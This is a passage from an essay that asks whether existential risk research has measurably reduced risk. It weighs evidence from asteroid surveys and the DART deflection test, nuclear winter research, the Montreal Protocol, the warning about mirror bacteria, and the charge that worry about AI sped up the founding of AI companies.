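Suppose the chance of a catastrophe used to be 0.2 per cent a year, and researchers say their advice has halved it to 0.1 per cent. The chance of twenty years in a row without a catastrophe is about 98.0 per cent (0.999^20) if they are right and about 96.1 per cent (0.998^20) if the risk has not changed. Twenty safe years are therefore only 1.02 times as likely if the advice worked, which is very weak evidence that it did. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should end up 50.5 per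 cent confident that the advice worked.

If the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1% when the advice has worked and 0.2% when it has failed, each safe year multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of the advice having worked by 0.999/0.998, or roughly 1.001. At that rate, the ratio would take about 1,100 years to reach 3, which is still only moderate evidence. A catastrophe wouldn't settle the matter either, because it would be only twice as likely in any given year if the advice had failed as if it had worked.

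Some researchers think survival is even weaker evidence than this. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people systematically underestimate how often the worst catastrophes happen, because these leave nobody to record them. Suppose each generation faces a 20 per cent chance of a super-eruption, and each eruption has a 50 per cent chance of ending all life. Survivors would typically find eruptions in only about 11 per cent of past generations.

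Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out a second effect. A world with a 20 per cent eruption rate has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 100 generations. A world with an 11 per cent rate is more than a hundred times as likely to last that long, so the survivors' existence is evidence for the lower rate. The two effects cancel out, and survivors can learn from their past much as they would from a series of coin tosses. If Thomas is right, safe years count as evidence, but twenty are far too few to support a conclusion.

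### Measuring risk indirectly

Researchers can instead measure things that should change long before the number of catastrophes does. They can count the hazards people have found, the dangerous stockpiles governments have cut and the disasters that nearly happened. They can also test safeguards and measure how quickly people respond to warnings.

Tests of safeguards are especially useful because they can show that a safeguard is failing. In 2024, MIT researchers reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 had sent them. If a repeat of the test finds that far fewer suppliers send the fragments, that will be good evidence that screening has improved, but it won't measure any change in the likelihood of a pandemic.

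Near misses are harder to interpret. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov stopped a submarine commander from using a nuclear weapon. In a chapter of the collection that Rees co-edited, SJ Beard and Rachel Bronson write that the incident was largely unknown until 2002. Anyone who counted near misses in 1990 would have left out one of the worst. A fall in reported incidents may mean that the world is safer or that officials are keeping more secrets.

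### Finding the large asteroids

Asteroids are the clearest case of a measured reduction in risk. In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to search for near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km wide, which might cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or a fifth of the total, according to *Astronomy* (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874, with an estimated 50 left to find, so about 95 per cent have been found. This share is uncertain because astronomers must estimate the total, and *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System* (2024) gives a range of 87 to 95 per cent.

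The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) explains how these discoveries change the estimated risk. Scientists multiply the expected deaths from an impact of each size by how often such impacts happen. When astronomers find an asteroid and work out that it will miss Earth, they remove it from the calculation. By the time they had found about 85 per cent of the large asteroids, the estimate had fallen from more than 1,000 deaths a year to 91. These are averages over a very long period, in which almost every year has no deaths and a very few have an enormous number.

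An asteroid about 1 km wide hits Earth roughly once every 700,000 years, which is a chance of about 1 in 7,000 per century. If astronomers have found 95 per cent of these asteroids and none of those found will hit in the next century, the remaining chance for that century is about 1 in 140,000, assuming the undiscovered ones have similar orbits.

The search has reduced risk in Bostrom's sense, which depends on what people know, even though astronomers haven't moved any of these asteroids. The National Research Council compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing a street, which doesn't change where the cars are. The search also gives people a chance to act if astronomers find an asteroid that is going to hit.

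### Pushing an asteroid off course

In September 2022 NASA tested one way to deflect an asteroid. It crashed a 580 kg spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither was a threat to Earth. *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* (2023) reports that the collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit by 33 minutes, and that debris flying off the asteroid contributed much of the push.

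NASA's spacecraft impact changed the asteroid Dimorphos more than models had predicted, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026). In November 2026 the European spacecraft Hera sent back pictures of a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos, which is now tumbling. Scientists need these details because a solid asteroid might throw off less debris than a loose one when hit, and so move less.

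*Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) reports that the collision also slowed the pair's motion around the Sun by about 12 micrometres per second. Over ten years that shifts them by about 10 km, while Earth is nearly 13,000 km across. NASA hit the smaller of the two asteroids with a light spacecraft, so a heavier one would deflect a small, solitary asteroid much more. Even so, a successful deflection would probably require many years of warning.

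Detection and warning have improved more than the ability to respond. In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid that seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. According to NASA, further observations had shown by late February 2025 that it would miss. But NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said about 60 per cent of asteroids over 140 metres were still undiscovered (The Washington Times, 2026). The newspaper also reported that there was currently no way to deflect them.

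A successful test therefore adds less protection than it seems to. Suppose astronomers have a 40 per cent chance of finding a medium-sized asteroid in time, a spacecraft has a 50 per cent chance of being ready, and the DART test raised the chance of deflecting the asteroid from 50 to 80 per cent. The overall chance of stopping the asteroid would then have risen from 10 to 16 per cent. Only the 40 per cent figure comes from the surveys, but the calculation shows why building a spacecraft and finding more asteroids might now help more than another test.

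### Who deserves the credit for asteroid defence

The link between the surveys and the lower estimate of risk is well documented, but the field of existential risk studies deserves very little credit for the surveys. Congress gave its order four years before Bostrom's founding paper and seven years before the Future of Humanity Institute opened. Astronomers were already estimating the danger and proposing a search before comet fragments struck Jupiter in 1994, an event that Astronomy magazine describes as a wake-up call for Congress and NASA.

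Open Philanthropy, later one of the field's main donors, didn't look into asteroids until most of the work on large ones was done. Its *Asteroid Detection* (2013) cites a projection by the astronomer Alan Harris that another 16 years of searching, costing about $1 billion, would cut expected deaths from 64 a year to 33. That is roughly $2 million for each death avoided, which is expensive compared with many other ways to save lives.

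A broad definition of the field could include those astronomers and count their surveys among its successes. The surveys would still be evidence about planetary science, which has telescopes and well-understood physics, and not about the newer centres' reports on AI or engineered pandemics. The reduction is also tiny compared with the other risks the field studies. A fall of about 1 in 7,000 per century is 0.014 percentage points, while the median expert in the forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent.

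### Nuclear winter and the two leaders

Research on nuclear winter may have had a much larger effect, but it is harder to establish. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both knew about the research. In February 1985, in footage used by Retro Report, Reagan said that "a great many reputable scientists" expected a nuclear war to have no victor, and he mentioned nuclear winter by name. According to Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Gorbachev told an interviewer in 1994 that he already knew of the report on nuclear winter when he took charge of the Soviet arsenal.

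The governments also made deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals. Beard and Bronson write that a 1987 treaty removed 2,692 missiles from service, and that the START treaty of 1991 eventually led to the removal of around 80 per cent of nuclear weapons. The claim that the leaders would have cut less, or later, without the research remains an inference.

Rueter and Kalil explain in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* that hawks used nuclear winter to argue for missile defence and more modern weapons, while doves used it to argue for arms control. Reagan was promoting missile defence at the time of his remark, so the remark is weak evidence that nuclear winter turned him towards disarmament.

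There are also strong rival explanations. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues from interviews with Reagan-era officials that the government listened to critics of the arms race, whose protests had begun before the nuclear winter study came out. The Soviet economy was struggling, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident had shown Gorbachev what radiation could do. von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms-control advisers*, describes three physicists and a historian whom Gorbachev listened to, so scientists could have influenced him through personal advice as well as climate models.

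Historians could test the claim by looking for references to nuclear winter in the notes and drafts behind particular Soviet proposals, such as Gorbachev's disarmament plan of January 1986. His later recollection is useful, but in the same answer he said that a thousandth of the arsenal would have been enough to destroy all life, so he may have wanted to disarm regardless of nuclear winter.

That remark also shows why a smaller stockpile is an imperfect measure of safety. If a thousandth of the arsenal had been enough, an 80 per cent cut would have left 200 times the necessary amount. Gorbachev was surely exaggerating, and having fewer weapons limits the damage from an all-out war. But the chance of war depends more on factors like false alarms and political crises, which a count of warheads doesn't measure.

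### The ozone agreement

Scientists can trace each step more fully for the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 researchers at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol and later tightened it into a ban.

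Part of this case is unusually well documented. Diplomats negotiated over the chemicals that the scientists had identified, countries stopped making them, and their measured concentrations in the air have since fallen. A United Nations assessment published in 2023 projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

We can only infer what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol, but the inference rests on well-tested chemistry. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues used a climate model to simulate a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. Two-thirds of the ozone in the simulation was gone by 2065. This probably overstates what the treaty achieved, because governments were unlikely to ignore rising skin cancer and damaged crops for eighty years. Chemical companies had also begun to develop substitutes, which made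 an agreement much easier.

Even if the benefit were much smaller, ozone depletion would be a better example than nuclear winter of research reducing a global risk. The credit again belongs to specialists, here atmospheric chemists, who worked long before anyone called themselves an existential risk researcher. They had some advantages that people studying AI or nuclear war lack, because the harm came from a few identifiable gases made by a small number of manufacturers, and they could measure it from the ground and by satellite.

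### The warning about mirror bacteria

The warning about mirror bacteria is recent, so existential risk research could have contributed to it. Many of life's molecules come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same forms for their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. It might therefore spread widely and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

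In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in the journal *Science* and in a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought making such an organism was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe. They also asked funders not to support such attempts.

Some of the researchers who warned against creating mirror life had once hoped to create it. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell with public funding before giving it up and helping to write the warning. Her decision is better evidence than a testimonial because she abandoned work that could have made her reputation. Outsiders can also read new papers and funders' rules to check whether others follow.

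Open Philanthropy helped fund the group that has since coordinated discussions on the subject, so the field's funding has a documented role. But many of the authors were mainstream biologists, including two Nobel laureates, and some might have reached the same conclusion without that funding.

The claim that the warning has lowered the risk is also an inference. If the technology is ten years away, the absence of mirror bacteria in the first few years proves nothing, for the same reason that twenty safe years prove so little. One determined laboratory could also make a mirror bacterium even if all the others stopped trying. Suppose ten laboratories would each have had an independent 5 per cent chance of making one. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent. If five of them stop, it falls to 23 per cent, and if nine stop, to 5 per cent. The last few laboratories matter most,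 and they may be the least willing to publish what they are doing.

A malicious person may also have learned from the warning about a weapon they hadn't thought of. That risk seems worth taking while the organism is so hard to make, since researchers might otherwise have developed the necessary methods without realising they could be used to make it.

### Whether worry about AI made AI more dangerous

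The most serious argument that the field has done harm is that people who feared advanced AI helped create the companies now racing to build it. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superhuman AI. Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded CSER, was also an early investor in DeepMind.

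OpenAI began in 2015 partly because its founders worried about AI and about Google's lead in it. In an email to Elon Musk that year, later released in a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing a prominent critic, but he made the claim unprompted, and Yudkowsky didn't want the credit.

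Anthropic has even closer links to the field. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 with safety as their stated purpose. Tallinn led its first large funding round, and Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX invested about $500 million the following year.

Some safety research also made AI more useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. They meant it as a step towards making AI do what people want, and OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

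These documents show that worry about AI helped to found and fund leading companies, but not that this made powerful AI arrive sooner. Google had the money and the staff to build it anyway, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Advances in chips and the revival of neural networks after 2012 also owed little to people worried about extinction. Christiano has argued that the training method had only a small effect on the pace of progress, because others would soon have developed something similar.

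This reply is convincing that someone would have built such AI anyway, but less convincing that they would have built it as soon. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out but was in no hurry to release it, and sped up once ChatGPT became popular. Without OpenAI, the race might have started a few years later, leaving more time for safety research and regulation.

Defenders also point out that worried founders can make a company safer. After Anthropic published its safety framework, for example, competitors followed with their own. On this view, some company was going to lead the race, so it is better if the people running it take the danger seriously. But each new company also adds to the competition that makes it harder to be cautious.

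Whether the field has reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe can depend on how much it sped up AI development, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the risk would have been 10 per cent without the field, and the field's safety work cuts that to 9 per cent. Suppose also that each year of lost preparation adds 0.3 percentage points. If the field brought powerful AI forward by two years, the overall risk is 9.6 per cent, a slight improvement. If the speed-up was five years, the risk is 10.5 per cent, higher than it would have been without the field. Nobody has reliable estimates of the real figures.

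The field's effect on AI risk could easily outweigh everything else in this comparison. If its influence on AI raised the chance of catastrophe this century by a tenth of a percentage point, it would have added about seven times as much risk as the asteroid surveys removed. A reduction of the same size would be the field's greatest achievement. Twenty years without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely in either case, so they would provide little evidence of which had happened.
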